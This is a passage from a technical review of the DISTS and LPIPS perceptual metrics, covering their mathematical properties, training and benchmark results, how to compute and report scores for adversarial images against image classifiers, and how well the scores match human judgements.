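The shifted stripes still average 0.5, so the texture term is 1. Both variances are 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so the structure term is −0.5 / 0.5 = −1. The score is 1 − (0.4 − 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.2. With these weights, no rearrangement of the stripes can score above 0.2, because rearranging them changes only the structure term, which can't fall below −1.

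Blur leaves the average of the stripe map at 0.5 but removes its variation, so its structure term drops to almost 0. The average of the edge map falls from 1 to 0, which brings its texture term to almost 0. Its structure term stays at 1 because the map is constant in both images, so blur removes no variation from it. The score is 1 − (0.4 + 0 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.5.

The order here depends on the edge map. If it had stayed at 1, the blurred image would have scored only 0.1, less than the shifted one. DISTS can rank blur as worse than movement only if the loss of detail lowers the average of some maps. This is likely with 1,475 maps, but not guaranteed.

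### Why the square root is a metric

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that is never negative, is the same in both directions, is 0 only for identical items, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third item is never shorter than the direct route. DISTS has the first three properties but not the last.

If a map averages 1, 2 and 3 in three images and c is negligible, the texture penalty 1 − t equals (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (μ₁² + μ₂²). The penalty is 0.2 between the first two images, 0.08 between the second and third, and 0.4 between the first and third. The first two penalties add up to 0.28, which is less than 0.4, so the penalty violates the triangle inequality. The square roots of the three penalties are 0.45, 0.28 and 0.63. They satisfy the inequality, since the first two add up to about 0.72.

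Ding and colleagues proved that √DISTS always obeys the inequality. Because the weights add up to 1, the score can be rewritten as a sum of penalties:

DISTS = Σₖ [αₖ(1 − tₖ) + βₖ(1 − sₖ)]

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, had already shown that the square roots of 1 − t and 1 − s are metrics. √DISTS adds the squares of such distances and takes the root, which preserves the triangle inequality. The third property comes from the zeroth layer. Ding and colleagues kept each of its weights at 0.02 or more during training, so the score can be 0 only if the raw pixels match.

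Being a metric does not guarantee that DISTS agrees with human judgments. A rule that assigns 0 to identical images and 1 to all other pairs is also a metric, but it doesn't measure how visible a change is. L2 is a metric too, and Brunet and colleagues call it an "extremely poor measure" of perceived quality, though it did well on added noise in the study by Fezza and colleagues.

### Training on ratings and on pairs of crops

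DISTS's agreement with human judgments has to come from its features and its 2,950 weights, two for each feature map. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights to match human ratings and, at the same time, to give a low score to two crops from the same texture. The ratings came from KADID-10k, a database of 81 photographs with 25 types of distortion at five strengths each. The crops were 256 by 256 pixels and came from 5,640 texture photographs.

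The training loss is

E = average of |DISTS(x, y) − q(y)| + λ × average of DISTS(z₁, z₂)

where q(y) is the rescaled human rating of the distorted image y, z₁ and z₂ are two crops from one texture, and λ is 1. If an image has a rating of 0.6 and DISTS gives 0.4, the first part is 0.2. If two crops of bark score 0.3, the second part adds 0.3.

Heavier structure weights help DISTS detect distortions, but they also raise the score between two different crops of the same texture. Ding and colleagues found that the texture weights must add up to more than the structure weights for DISTS to tolerate texture resampling reasonably well.

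LPIPS has an arbitrary scale, whereas DISTS was trained to reproduce people's ratings of images. Its scores vary almost linearly with the ratings in TID2013, a database not used in its training. But these ratings measure how bad an image looks, so they don't give a threshold below which viewers stop noticing a change. DISTS was trained on KADID-10k, which consists of traditional distortions such as noise, blur and compression, so its training, like that of LPIPS, included no adversarial images.

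Training made DISTS only partly tolerant of differences between samples of the same texture. Zhao and Simoncelli (2026), in *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion*, measured the distance between random crops of the same photograph for nine textures. For grass, the average distance was 0.273 with DISTS and 0.288 with LPIPS. Across all nine textures, the averages ranged from 0.207 to 0.273 with DISTS and from 0.130 to 0.436 with LPIPS, so DISTS varies much less from one texture to another.

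Zhao and Simoncelli also compared real crops with synthetic imitations from three methods. A metric should place two real crops closer together than a real crop and an imitation. By their averages, DISTS did this for four of the nine textures, LPIPS for none, and DreamSim, a learned metric from 2023, for seven. Many of the differences are tiny, but DISTS clearly doesn't solve the problem it was built for.

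*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) reports average DISTS scores of 0.085 to 0.148 for one group of attacks and 0.155 to 0.410 for attacks crafted on substitute models. The averages in the first group are all lower than the score between two crops of the same lawn.

An image can score near 0.1 on DISTS even when its pixels have changed substantially. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) rebuilt photographs from a vision network's features. Their reconstructions average 0.104 on DISTS, but the reported pixel error corresponds to roughly 26 steps out of 255, more than three times an adversarial budget of 8/255.

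### DISTS and LPIPS on the same tests

On BAPPS, the dataset of forced choices, the two metrics perform almost equally well. Ding and colleagues report 0.689 for DISTS, 0.692 for the calibrated VGG version of LPIPS and 0.739 for people. This small gap is doubtful, because the six test-set scores they list for DISTS average 0.693. Seidler and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 and got 68.3% for DISTS and 66.7% to 68.7% for four versions of LPIPS. The tie is to DISTS's credit, because only LPIPS was trained on BAPPS.

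DISTS does better on databases of ratings and rankings. The table shows rank correlations with human judgements from the two 2020 papers by Ding and colleagues. The last column gives the best handcrafted metric (one designed without a neural network).

| Database | Images | DISTS | LPIPS (VGG) | Best handcrafted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | Traditional distortions | 0.954 | 0.932 | 0.967 (MAD) |
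| CSIQ | Traditional distortions | 0.929 | 0.876 | 0.950 (GMSD) |
| TID2013 | Traditional distortions | 0.830 | 0.670 | 0.897 (VSI) |
| FLT | Denoised photographs | 0.636 | 0.457 | 0.555 (FSIM) |
| Lai16 | Deblurred photographs | 0.754 | 0.347 | 0.600 (CW-SSIM) |
| QADS | Enlarged photographs | 0.809 | 0.669 | 0.815 (VIF) |
| SHRQ | Photographs with haze removed | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.740 (PSNR) |
| SynTEX | Synthetic textures | 0.923 | 0.663 | 0.820 (IGSTQA) |
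| TQD | Damaged, resampled and synthetic textures | 0.910 | 0.392 | 0.802 (IGSTQA) |

Most of the gap on TID2013 comes from the training data. When Ding and colleagues retrained LPIPS on KADID-10k, its correlation rose from 0.670 to 0.824, close to DISTS's 0.830. KADID-10k contains similar kinds of distortion to TID2013, while BAPPS consists of judgments about small patches. The published figures are therefore weak evidence that the DISTS formula itself is better on ordinary distortions.

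DISTS handles textures better than LPIPS. On TQD, LPIPS reached a correlation of only 0.401 even after retraining. Ding and colleagues then changed it into DISTS one step at a time. Adding L2 pooling and the raw image raised the correlation only to 0.409. Replacing the position-by-position distance with averages and correlations over whole feature maps raised it to 0.795, and training on pairs of crops raised it to 0.910. The crop training slightly lowered the correlation on TID2013, from 0.835 to 0.830.

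TQD is a favourable test for DISTS. Ding and colleagues built it themselves from ten textures and had ten people rank the images. They included new crops of each texture, and DISTS was trained to rate crops of the same texture as similar. SynTEX is better evidence because other researchers built it, and DISTS leads by a wide margin there too.

Older metrics score highest on LIVE, CSIQ and TID2013. Ding and colleagues suspect that researchers have tuned their metrics to these databases through years of reuse. VSI's drop on less familiar images supports this. It is the best metric on TID2013, at 0.897, but scores only 0.295 on the deblurred photographs in Lai16. In their 2021 paper, they also point to KADID-10k, where DISTS beats VSI by 0.887 to 0.879, but this is weak evidence because DISTS was fitted to that database. For an attack that only adds noise, a good handcrafted metric may predict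 ratings at least as well as DISTS.

LPIPS matched human preferences better than DISTS in one of the comparisons. In their study of optimisation, Ding and colleagues trained networks to restore or compress photographs, each with a different metric as its training goal, and asked people which of two results looked better. On these choices LPIPS scored 0.761 and DISTS 0.725, against 0.832 for people. DISTS's lowest score was 0.602, on denoising. Networks trained with either metric tended to leave noise in smooth areas, where it can be mistaken for texture. This suggests that tolerating changes in texture can do harm.

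DISTS also tolerates small movements of the whole image. Ding and colleagues shifted the original images in LIVE sideways by 5%, rotated them by 3 degrees, enlarged them by 5%, or did all three, then compared them with the distorted images again. Over the whole set, the rank correlation between scores and ratings was 0.928 for DISTS, 0.779 for LPIPS and 0.190 for SSIM.

However, nobody rated the new pairs. The researchers assumed that the old ratings still applied, which is reasonable for measuring how good a picture looks but less so for measuring whether a viewer can tell two pictures apart. A 5% shift is 11 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and viewers in Ghildyal and Liu's test often noticed a shift of only two pixels.

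## Computing and reporting the scores

LPIPS and DISTS return a number for almost any two images of the same size, even if the user prepared them wrongly. Different programs also compute different functions under the name LPIPS. A published score therefore means little unless the researchers state how they prepared the images, which version of the metric they ran and which images they scored.

### Preparing the two images

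The scores should be computed on the altered image after it has been saved in the form the model will receive and loaded again. An attack works with fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Saving rounds each value, changing it by up to 0.5 on that scale, which can undo the attack.

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* reports this problem for Latent-HSJA, an attack that starts from an image of another class and moves it towards the original while staying just across the classifier's decision boundary. Many of its images return to the original class once saved. With 360 queries to the classifier per image, the attack left 37.9% of images correctly classified. With 7,200 queries, the images were closer to their originals, but the share correctly classified rose to 45.2%.

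Rounding hardly matters for larger perturbations. *RAID* tested nine detectors of AI-generated images on adversarial images with budgets of 8/255 or more, stored both as PNG files and as unrounded numbers. The detectors' AUROC, which measures how well they separate real from generated images on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by at most 0.01 between the two formats. With a budget of 1/255, however, rounding erases every change smaller than half the budget.

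PNG preserves the rounded values exactly, but JPEG compression alters them further. If the system under attack receives JPEG files, the original and the altered image should both be compressed in the same way, so that the compression isn't measured as part of the attack. Testing the attack and computing the score should both use the saved file, so that the success rate and the distance refer to the same image.

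The two images also need the same crop and size, preferably the size at which the attack ran. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so if one pixel rises by 8 steps and its neighbour falls by 8, halving the image can remove both changes and lower the score. The *RAID* researchers cut a 256 by 256 pixel square from the centre of each picture instead of shrinking it. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed all their scores at 224 by 224 pixels in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*.

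The range of pixel values is easy to get wrong because it differs between measures. In one study, Dai and colleagues used values from 0 to 1 for a version of SSIM, −1 to 1 for LPIPS, and whole numbers from 0 to 255 for FID, which compares two sets of images. DISTS programs normally take values from 0 to 1.

An LPIPS program written for images with values from −1 to 1 will also run on an image with values from 0 to 1 without an error message, because those values fit within the wider range. But 0 then stands for mid-grey instead of black, and the picture loses half its contrast, so a change of 8/255 counts as 4/255. Scoring a pair of images with a known result will reveal the mistake, but comparing an image with itself won't, because the result is 0 in any range.

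### Several functions called LPIPS

An LPIPS score depends on the backbone, on whether the program applies the learned channel weights, and on whether it squares the distance. With three backbones, that makes 12 possible functions.

In their software's documentation, Zhang and colleagues recommend AlexNet, the default, for scoring images. For optimisation, where a program repeatedly changes an image or a network to lower the score, they suggest VGG, which is closer to the traditional perceptual loss. The two backbones do about equally well on BAPPS, so it matters more that a paper names its backbone than which one it uses.

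For example, two papers that score the standard PGD attack use photographs from the same competition dataset but compute LPIPS with different networks. *AFLOW* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that alters an image's representation inside a reversible neural network instead of adding noise to its pixels. It compares this attack with PGD and others, and reports LPIPS scores computed with VGG. Dai and colleagues used AlexNet.

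| PGD images | PSNR | Typical pixel error | DISTS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AFLOW* (LPIPS with VGG) | 33.2 | about 5.6 steps of 255 | 0.138 | 0.213 |
| Dai and colleagues (LPIPS with AlexNet) | 28.6 | about 9.5 steps of 255 | 0.172 | 0.155 |

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and higher values mean smaller errors. Dai and colleagues' images differ more from their originals than Liu and colleagues' images do when measured by PSNR or DISTS, but less when measured by LPIPS. The different backbones are a likely reason, though the two teams also attacked different models, and Liu and colleagues scored only the images that fooled the model.

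Squaring causes a different kind of confusion. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, leave out the learned weights and use the ordinary distance between the two sets of features, where Zhang and colleagues use the squared distance. In the notation of the original formula, their version is

D(x, x̂) = √( Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖aₗₚ − bₗₚ‖² )

The expression under the root is the original formula with every weight set to 1, so D² = d. A bound of D ≤ 0.5 therefore means d ≤ 0.25. Anyone who mistook 0.5 for a score on the original scale would think the bound allows twice as much change as it does. The gap depends on the score, since squaring turns 0.1 into 0.01 but leaves 1 unchanged.

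Unweighted LPIPS scores can't be converted into weighted ones, because the weighted score depends on which channels differ. Suppose that two altered images each have a squared feature difference of 0.04, and so an unweighted score of 0.04. If the first image's difference lies in channels with a weight of 0.5, the software's weighted score is 0.02. If the second image's difference lies in channels with a weight of 0.1, the weighted score is 0.004. Scores from different backbones can't be converted into each other either.

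Even converting between squared and unsquared scores works only for single images, because the square root of an average is not the average of the square roots. Suppose attack A has squared scores of 0.04 and 0.36 on two images, while attack B scores 0.18 on both. The averages are 0.20 for A and 0.18 for B, so B looks less visible. The square roots are 0.20 and 0.60 for A, which average 0.40, and about 0.42 on both images for B, so now A looks less visible. A reader comparing two papers that use different forms therefore needs the score of every image.

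### Summarising the scores

The score for each pair of images should be kept, because the mean may not be close to any of them. If 90 pairs score 0.02 and ten score 0.50, the mean is 0.068. The median is 0.02, and the 95th percentile, the value that at most 5% of scores exceed, is 0.50. Reporting these two values shows that most changes are small and a few are large.

The scores that matter most depend on the attacker. An attacker who can choose among a hundred altered photographs will send one of the least changed, but one who needs a particular photograph to pass may have to send a heavily changed one. Reporting the median, a high percentile and the maximum covers both situations. Printing the highest-scoring images next to their originals lets readers judge the worst cases for themselves.

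In *RAID*, the spread of LPIPS scores grows with the perturbation budget. The average is 0.24 (standard deviation 0.13) at 16/255 and 0.40 (standard deviation 0.16) at 32/255. An image one standard deviation above the average at 16/255 scores 0.37, close to the average at 32/255.

### Attacks that succeed on different images

Papers often average the scores over the images on which an attack succeeded. This seems reasonable, since a failed attack produces no adversarial example. But a weak attack may succeed only on images that need little change, while a stronger attack also succeeds on difficult ones. The averages then describe different sets of photographs. In this invented example, the ranking reverses:

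| Image | LPIPS, attack A | LPIPS, attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 3 | fails | 0.16 |
| 4 | fails | 0.20 |
| Average over own successes | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Average over images 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Attack B has a lower score than attack A on the two images where both attacks succeeded. But when each attack's scores are averaged over its own successes, A appears less than half as visible as B. B's average is higher only because it includes images 3 and 4, where A failed to fool the model.

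In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) guard against this effect. They study attacks with an L1 budget, which lets an attack put most of its total change into a few values. They cap the largest single change and measure how the cap affects the success rate and the scores. With the APGD attack, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate on a standard ImageNet classifier from 89.4% to 85.5%, the median LPIPS from 0.0155 to 0.0049, and the median DISTS from 0.0194 to 0.0074.

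Because the capped attack succeeded less often, it might have scored better only by losing the difficult images. The researchers therefore also compared the two versions on images where both succeeded. The capped version still scored better, so the improvement is not just a product of selection. The median difference in LPIPS was −0.0105, with a 95% interval from −0.0115 to −0.0097 based on resampling the images 2,000 times.

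For another attack, SLIDE, the two medians differ by 0.0025, while the median difference on shared images is 0.0019. Selection may explain part of this gap, but the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians, even when both are computed on the same images.

Shirian and colleagues compare each capped attack only with its own uncapped version. A ranking of several attacks should use the images on which all of them succeeded. Each additional attack can shrink this set, and the images that remain tend to be easy to attack. It helps to report the number of shared images and each attack's scores on all its successes, because the shared set can leave out difficult images on which a strong attack succeeds.

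Including failed images creates a different problem, since an attack that returned every photograph unchanged would have a perfect score of 0. Latent-SimBA is the weakest of six new attacks in *Score-based Black-box Attack*, yet it has the best result on all seven full-reference metrics. Its LPIPS is 0.077, but classifiers still labelled 79.6% of its images correctly. Latent-ZOsignSGD has a worse LPIPS, 0.108, but reduced accuracy to 21.3%.

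Dai and colleagues compare attacks at equal success rates, because an attack with a lower LPIPS may also succeed less often. They study transfer attacks, which use one model to create an adversarial image that should also fool others. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, PGD has an LPIPS of 0.155 and a success rate of 32%, while a stronger attack called OPS has an LPIPS of 0.293 and a success rate of 96%.

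The researchers then varied the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 and plotted each score against the success rate. Stronger attacks reached PGD's 32% success rate with much smaller budgets and better scores. To reach about 50%, MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255, while MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. In a test with a different source model, five attacks with success rates of about 63% had LPIPS scores ranging from 0.042 to 0.320.

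Equal success rates don't guarantee that two attacks succeed on the same images, so this method complements the comparison on shared images. Tuning an attack on the same images used to score it can also bias the result. Dai and colleagues propose an addition to existing attacks that lowers LPIPS by 17% on average at 16/255. For each attack, they chose the strength of this addition that scored best on the 1,000 images they also used for the final results. With only one setting to tune and 1,000 images, the bias is probably small, but tuning on separate images would have avoided it.

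### Images without an original

Some unrestricted attacks produce images that have no original. NatADiff, one of the attacks compared in *Score-based Black-box Attack*, generates a new image from a class label, such as "dog", and steers it so that a classifier misclassifies it. The comparison pairs each generated image with a different photograph of the same class, as a footnote to the results explains, and reports an LPIPS of 0.738 and a DISTS of 0.410.

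These scores measure the difference between two different dogs, so they would be high even if the generated image looked perfectly real. Including them can also distort a summary. In the paper, the highest DISTS score for attacks crafted on substitute models is 0.410 with NatADiff included, but 0.259 among those that edit a given photograph.

Generated images should be tested in a study like *SCOOTER*, which shows people each image on its own. No-reference metrics, which rate a single image, are a cheaper but weaker substitute. One of them, NIQE, measures how far an image departs from the usual statistics of natural photographs, so lower scores are better. NatADiff's images average 6.74, compared with 5.64 for the clean photographs. Unlike the LPIPS score, this comparison makes sense for images that have no original.

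An attack that edits a photograph has an original to compare against, even if it recolours or redraws most of the picture. Some of these attacks first reconstruct the photograph with a diffusion model, which may already change it slightly. The reference should still be the original photograph, because using the reconstruction would leave part of the difference that a viewer could see out of the score.

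### Three ways to present the results

Liu and colleagues compare *AFLOW* with ten other attacks on eight metrics. *AFLOW* has the best LPIPS, 0.010, and the best DISTS, 0.020. The closest competitor, Chroma-Shift, has 0.020 and 0.025. The table contains a single figure for each attack and metric, with no measure of spread, so readers can't tell whether the 0.005 gap in DISTS is larger than the normal variation between images. Each figure also covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the selection problem applies to the whole table.

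Liu and colleagues don't give the budget or the attacked model for these scores. PGD's PSNR of 33.2 implies a typical error of about 5.6/255, so the PGD images must come from a larger budget than those in the paper's success-rate tables, which stop at 4/255. It is unclear whether *AFLOW* had the same budget as PGD, and a smaller one would by itself improve its scores.

The table also seems to contain an error. UQI, an older quality index, can't exceed 1, but the values for stAdv, Chroma-Shift and AdvFlow are between 7.7 and 11.9. Their L2 distances are all just below 1, so the two rows have probably been swapped in these columns. Even after correcting the swap, stAdv's L2 would be about a fifth of *AFLOW*'s, although its PSNR indicates a larger pixel error, so the columns probably use different units as well. Stating the pixel range next to the scores would have made a mismatch in units easier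 to spot.

*RAID* reports less, but its results are easier to interpret. It gives the mean and standard deviation of LPIPS and SSIM at each budget, over all the images in the dataset. SSIM falls from 0.85 at 8/255 to 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The paper concludes only that the smallest budget causes the least measured distortion, and does not call the perturbations imperceptible. The scores cannot support a stronger conclusion, because only experiments with people can determine whether any value marks the limit of visibility.

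Dai and colleagues report the most measures, with nine. Six of them, including LPIPS and DISTS, compare the altered image with its original, two rate the altered image alone, and FID scores the whole set. They also describe most of the software settings, including the backbone and input range for LPIPS. But the nine measures are not independent evidence, because six of them compare the same pairs of images.

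The measures can also rank attacks differently. Among the seven existing attacks in the study, MDCSMI has the worst LPIPS (0.343) and OPS the worst DISTS (0.276), yet OPS has the best NIQE (6.75). A researcher who picked one measure after seeing the results could present OPS as either the least or the most damaging to the image. Choosing the main metric in advance and reporting the others too prevents this. If an attack is designed to lower one of the metrics, that metric can't serve as independent evidence of the attack's image quality.

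### Checklist

A paper that reports LPIPS or DISTS for adversarial images should include:

- the file format, image size and crop, with success and distance measured on the same saved files
- the software and its version, and the pixel range it expects
- for LPIPS, the backbone, whether the learned weights are on, and whether the distance is squared
- the attacked model, the budget and the success rate next to every score
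- the median, a high percentile and the maximum, along with the worst image pairs
- the set of images behind each figure, and a comparison on images where all attacks succeeded, with their number
- the images used for tuning, if they overlap with the test images
- the reference for each altered image, or a statement that none exists

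## How well the scores match what people see

Most evidence that LPIPS and DISTS match human judgement comes from images with blur, noise, compression or similar damage. Few researchers have compared either metric with people's judgements of adversarial images, and those who did asked viewers different questions. In some experiments people compared an altered image with its original, but in the largest recent one they saw each image alone.

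### Ratings of added noise

In 2019, Fezza and colleagues had people rate 360 adversarial images, made by attacking each of 12 photographs with six methods at five strengths.

MAD, a handcrafted metric, matched the ratings most closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.977 and a rank correlation of 0.973. PSNR and L2 both had a rank correlation of 0.958, because they rank images of equal size in the same order. The study didn't include LPIPS or DISTS, but they could improve only slightly on these correlations for attacks that only add noise.

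### Seven attacks in a same-or-different test

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS on a wider range of attacks. They followed the just-noticeable-difference procedure from the original LPIPS study, showing each image for one second. The image pairs came from seven attacks, each at three strengths, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The team collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs. Participants called only 4.1% of identical pairs different.

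One attack limits the L-infinity norm of the change to the image, and another limits its L2 norm. A third changes the coefficients that JPEG compression stores, stAdv moves pixels, and ReColorAdv applies one colour transformation to every pixel. The last two, PPGD and LPA, keep the image within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original. The table shows each attack's perceptibility, which is the share of altered pairs that participants called different.

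| Attack | Limits used | Small limit | Medium limit | Large limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 600, 1,200 and 2,400 (pixel values 0 to 255) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| stAdv | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
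| LPA | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

At the small limits, the detection rates for five of the seven attacks are within four percentage points of the false-alarm rate, so viewers who see the images only briefly rarely notice these attacks. The 39% detection rate for an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is between the 27.4% that Zhao and colleagues measured and the more than 80% that Redgrave and Czajka found.

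The three studies also make it hard to assume that people won't see changes made within a smaller budget. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which adds noise to photographs so that image generators can't learn from them, calls its 4/255 noise imperceptible. At that budget, Laidlaw and colleagues' participants said 11% of image pairs were different, and a majority of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed the change.

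PPGD and LPA show how much visibility can vary under the same LPIPS limit. At a limit of 0.5, participants called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different. LPA was more noticeable even at 0.25 than PPGD was at 0.5. These are upper limits, so part of the difference may arise because PPGD's images stay further below theirs. Either way, reporting only an attack's LPIPS limit doesn't show how visible its changes are.

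The paper describes these results more favorably than they warrant. It calls LPA imperceptible but reports its success at the limit of 0.5, where viewers answered "different" more than six times as often as for identical pairs. It also describes limits with the same label as similarly perceptible, but the figures for the limits labeled medium range from 9% to 42%.

The percentages may not apply to attacks on ordinary classifiers. Each attack had to fool a classifier trained to resist it, and such perturbations can look different from those that fool an ordinary classifier. The sample sizes are also unclear. The paper gives about 1,000 answers for each combination of attack and limit, but 14,000 answers spread over 21 combinations come to about 670 each. Even with 670 answers each, the gap between 9% and 27% is far too large to be due to chance.

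### Why averages agree better than single images

To test LPIPS, Laidlaw and colleagues averaged the distances for each attack and compared the averages with how perceptible the attacks were. The correlation was 0.94 with AlexNet as the backbone. A normally trained ResNet-50 did almost as well, and even a network with random weights did better than L2. They used their own version of LPIPS, which omits the learned weights and the squaring, so the result is more direct evidence for the approach than for the standard software.

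This is good evidence that LPIPS compares different kinds of attack better than L2 does. But the correlation describes averages over many pairs, and averaging hides how badly a metric may do on single images. In this invented example, three attacks each alter three photographs:

| Attack | LPIPS of the three images | Viewers who notice | Average LPIPS | Average share who notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
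| A | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.20 | 20% |
| B | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 40%, 30%, 20% | 0.30 | 30% |
| C | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 50%, 40%, 30% | 0.40 | 40% |

The three pairs of averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1. Across the nine images the correlation is 0, and within each attack viewers notice the changes least in the image with the highest LPIPS. This could happen if LPIPS responded strongly to changes in busy textures, which people overlook. Real data are unlikely to be so extreme, but the example shows that a correlation of 0.94 between averages is compatible with almost any correlation across individual images.

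The choice of limits also helps the scores match what people see. For every attack, including ReColorAdv and stAdv, each limit is twice the one before it, so perceptibility ranges from 6% to 75%. Any measure that grows with the strength of an attack will follow part of that rise. A harder test is whether LPIPS can order attacks that people notice about equally often, or images from a single attack. Laidlaw and colleagues released their images and answers, so others can run both tests, though five answers per pair give only a rough estimate for each image.

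### Two attacks scored with LPIPS and DISTS

Aydin and colleagues report both metrics alongside a human study. Their attack, chroma-shift, slightly moves an image's colour information and leaves its brightness unchanged, because people are less sensitive to errors in colour than in brightness. They compare it with stAdv, which moves brightness and colour together.

Participants saw two images side by side for as long as they liked. The left one was always an original, and they had to say whether the right one was the same or "a slightly distorted version of it". They answered "same" for 87.0% of identical pairs, 77.5% of chroma-shift pairs and 50.5% of stAdv pairs.

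Some of the "different" answers must be false alarms. Suppose that viewers who don't see a change call a pair different as often as they do when the images are identical. If f is the false-alarm rate and p is the share of altered pairs called different, the share who really saw the change is

(p − f) / (1 − f)

This gives (0.225 − 0.130) / 0.870, or about 11%, for chroma-shift and about 42% for stAdv. In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, where viewers had one second per image, the same correction gives 4%, 13% and 34% for stAdv at the three limits.

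| Attack on the competition photographs | LPIPS | DISTS | Pairs called different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chroma-shift, moves of less than one pixel | 0.008 | 0.008 | 22.5% for chroma-shift (version not stated) |
| Chroma-shift, unrestricted | 0.009 | 0.010 | as above |
| C&W (adds noise to pixel values) | 0.013 | 0.009 | not tested |
| stAdv | 0.021 | 0.040 | 49.5% |
| Identical pairs | 0 | 0 | 13.0% |

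LPIPS and DISTS both rank chroma-shift and stAdv in the same order as the participants did. This is weak support for either metric, because a random ranking of two attacks would be right half the time. Participants did not see C&W images, which would have made a more informative comparison because the two metrics rank them differently. C&W images are further from the originals than unrestricted chroma-shift images when measured by LPIPS, but slightly closer when measured by DISTS.

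The study used only the first ten photographs in the competition dataset, while the scores are averages over every successful attack on about 900 colourful images. Those ten may have had higher or lower scores than the rest, and a few unusual photographs could have shifted the percentages.

The paper is also inconsistent in several places. For small CIFAR-10 images, chroma-shift's DISTS is 0.009 in the text but 0.019 in the table. The text and the tables also differ on which dataset received targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. The paper reports 77 participants with 30 answers each, which makes 2,310, but gives a total of 1,860. The total is probably the mistake, since the three percentages correspond to 670, 597 and 389 answers out of 770, and 77 people judging ten pairs of each kind would give 770 answers per kind.

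These averages are the only comparison between DISTS and human viewers in the studies discussed here. None of the studies correlates DISTS with human answers for individual adversarial images, so the main reason to use it on such images is its record with ordinary distortions.

### Images judged without the original

Fazlija and colleagues asked whether altered images look real to people who can't compare them with the original. They invited 599 people and kept 346 after tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. The colour test mattered because three of the six attacks work by recolouring. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, while cAdv and NCF recolour regions. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models to redraw the picture.

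None of the seven attacks came close to the allowed difference of 0.2 points between altered and real images. Among the first six, AdvPP had the smallest gap, 1.1 points, but fooled the classifier on only 8% of the photographs. NCF fooled it on 92% and had the largest gap, 2.7 points. The seventh attack, designed to transfer between models, had a gap of 1.0. All the attacks had to fool a classifier hardened against small perturbations, so they may have made larger changes than an ordinary classifier would require.

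People's ratings of an image depend on the other images they see. Participants who saw AdvPP's images gave the real photographs an average of 0.59, compared with roughly 0.9 to 1.0 in four of the other studies, because the convincing fakes made them doubt the real photographs too. A rating of −0.5 for altered images is therefore hard to interpret without the rating for real photographs from the same study.

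The researchers also compared 15 full-reference metrics, including LPIPS but not DISTS, with the average rating of each altered image. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a learned metric from 2024 that uses a network's high-level features to weigh damage in the low-level ones. In the table, a positive rank correlation means that the metric tends to rank images in the same order as people do. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the numbers of participants and rated images.

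| Attack | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Ratings per altered image | TOPIQ | Best of 15 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | about 10 | 0.097 | 0.097 (TOPIQ) |
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | about 9 | 0.459 | 0.459 (TOPIQ) |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | about 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 (TOPIQ) |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | about 2 | 0.267 | 0.267 (TOPIQ) |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | about 3 | −0.057 | 0.169 (PieAPP) |
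| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | about 2 | 0.127 | 0.149 (PSNR) |

The paper shows LPIPS's correlations only in a chart, but they can't exceed the best result for each attack, so they are at most 0.459 for SemanticAdv, 0.267 for DiffAttack and 0.17 for the other four attacks. The same limits apply to MAD, which reached 0.973 in the study by Fezza and colleagues.

The ratings themselves explain part of this drop in correlation. An average of two ratings is a noisy estimate of how an image looks, and that noise lowers the correlation of even a perfect metric. Nearly all of NCF's images also scored close to the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to predict. But AdvPP's images received about ten ratings each and averaged well above the bottom, and still no metric's correlation exceeded 0.1, so noise alone is a poor explanation for that result.

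The scores may differ from people's ratings because the participants never saw the original images, which the metrics use for comparison. According to Fazlija and colleagues, the ACA attack produces entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the input. It has the worst average TOPIQ score of the six attacks, but people rated its images third best.

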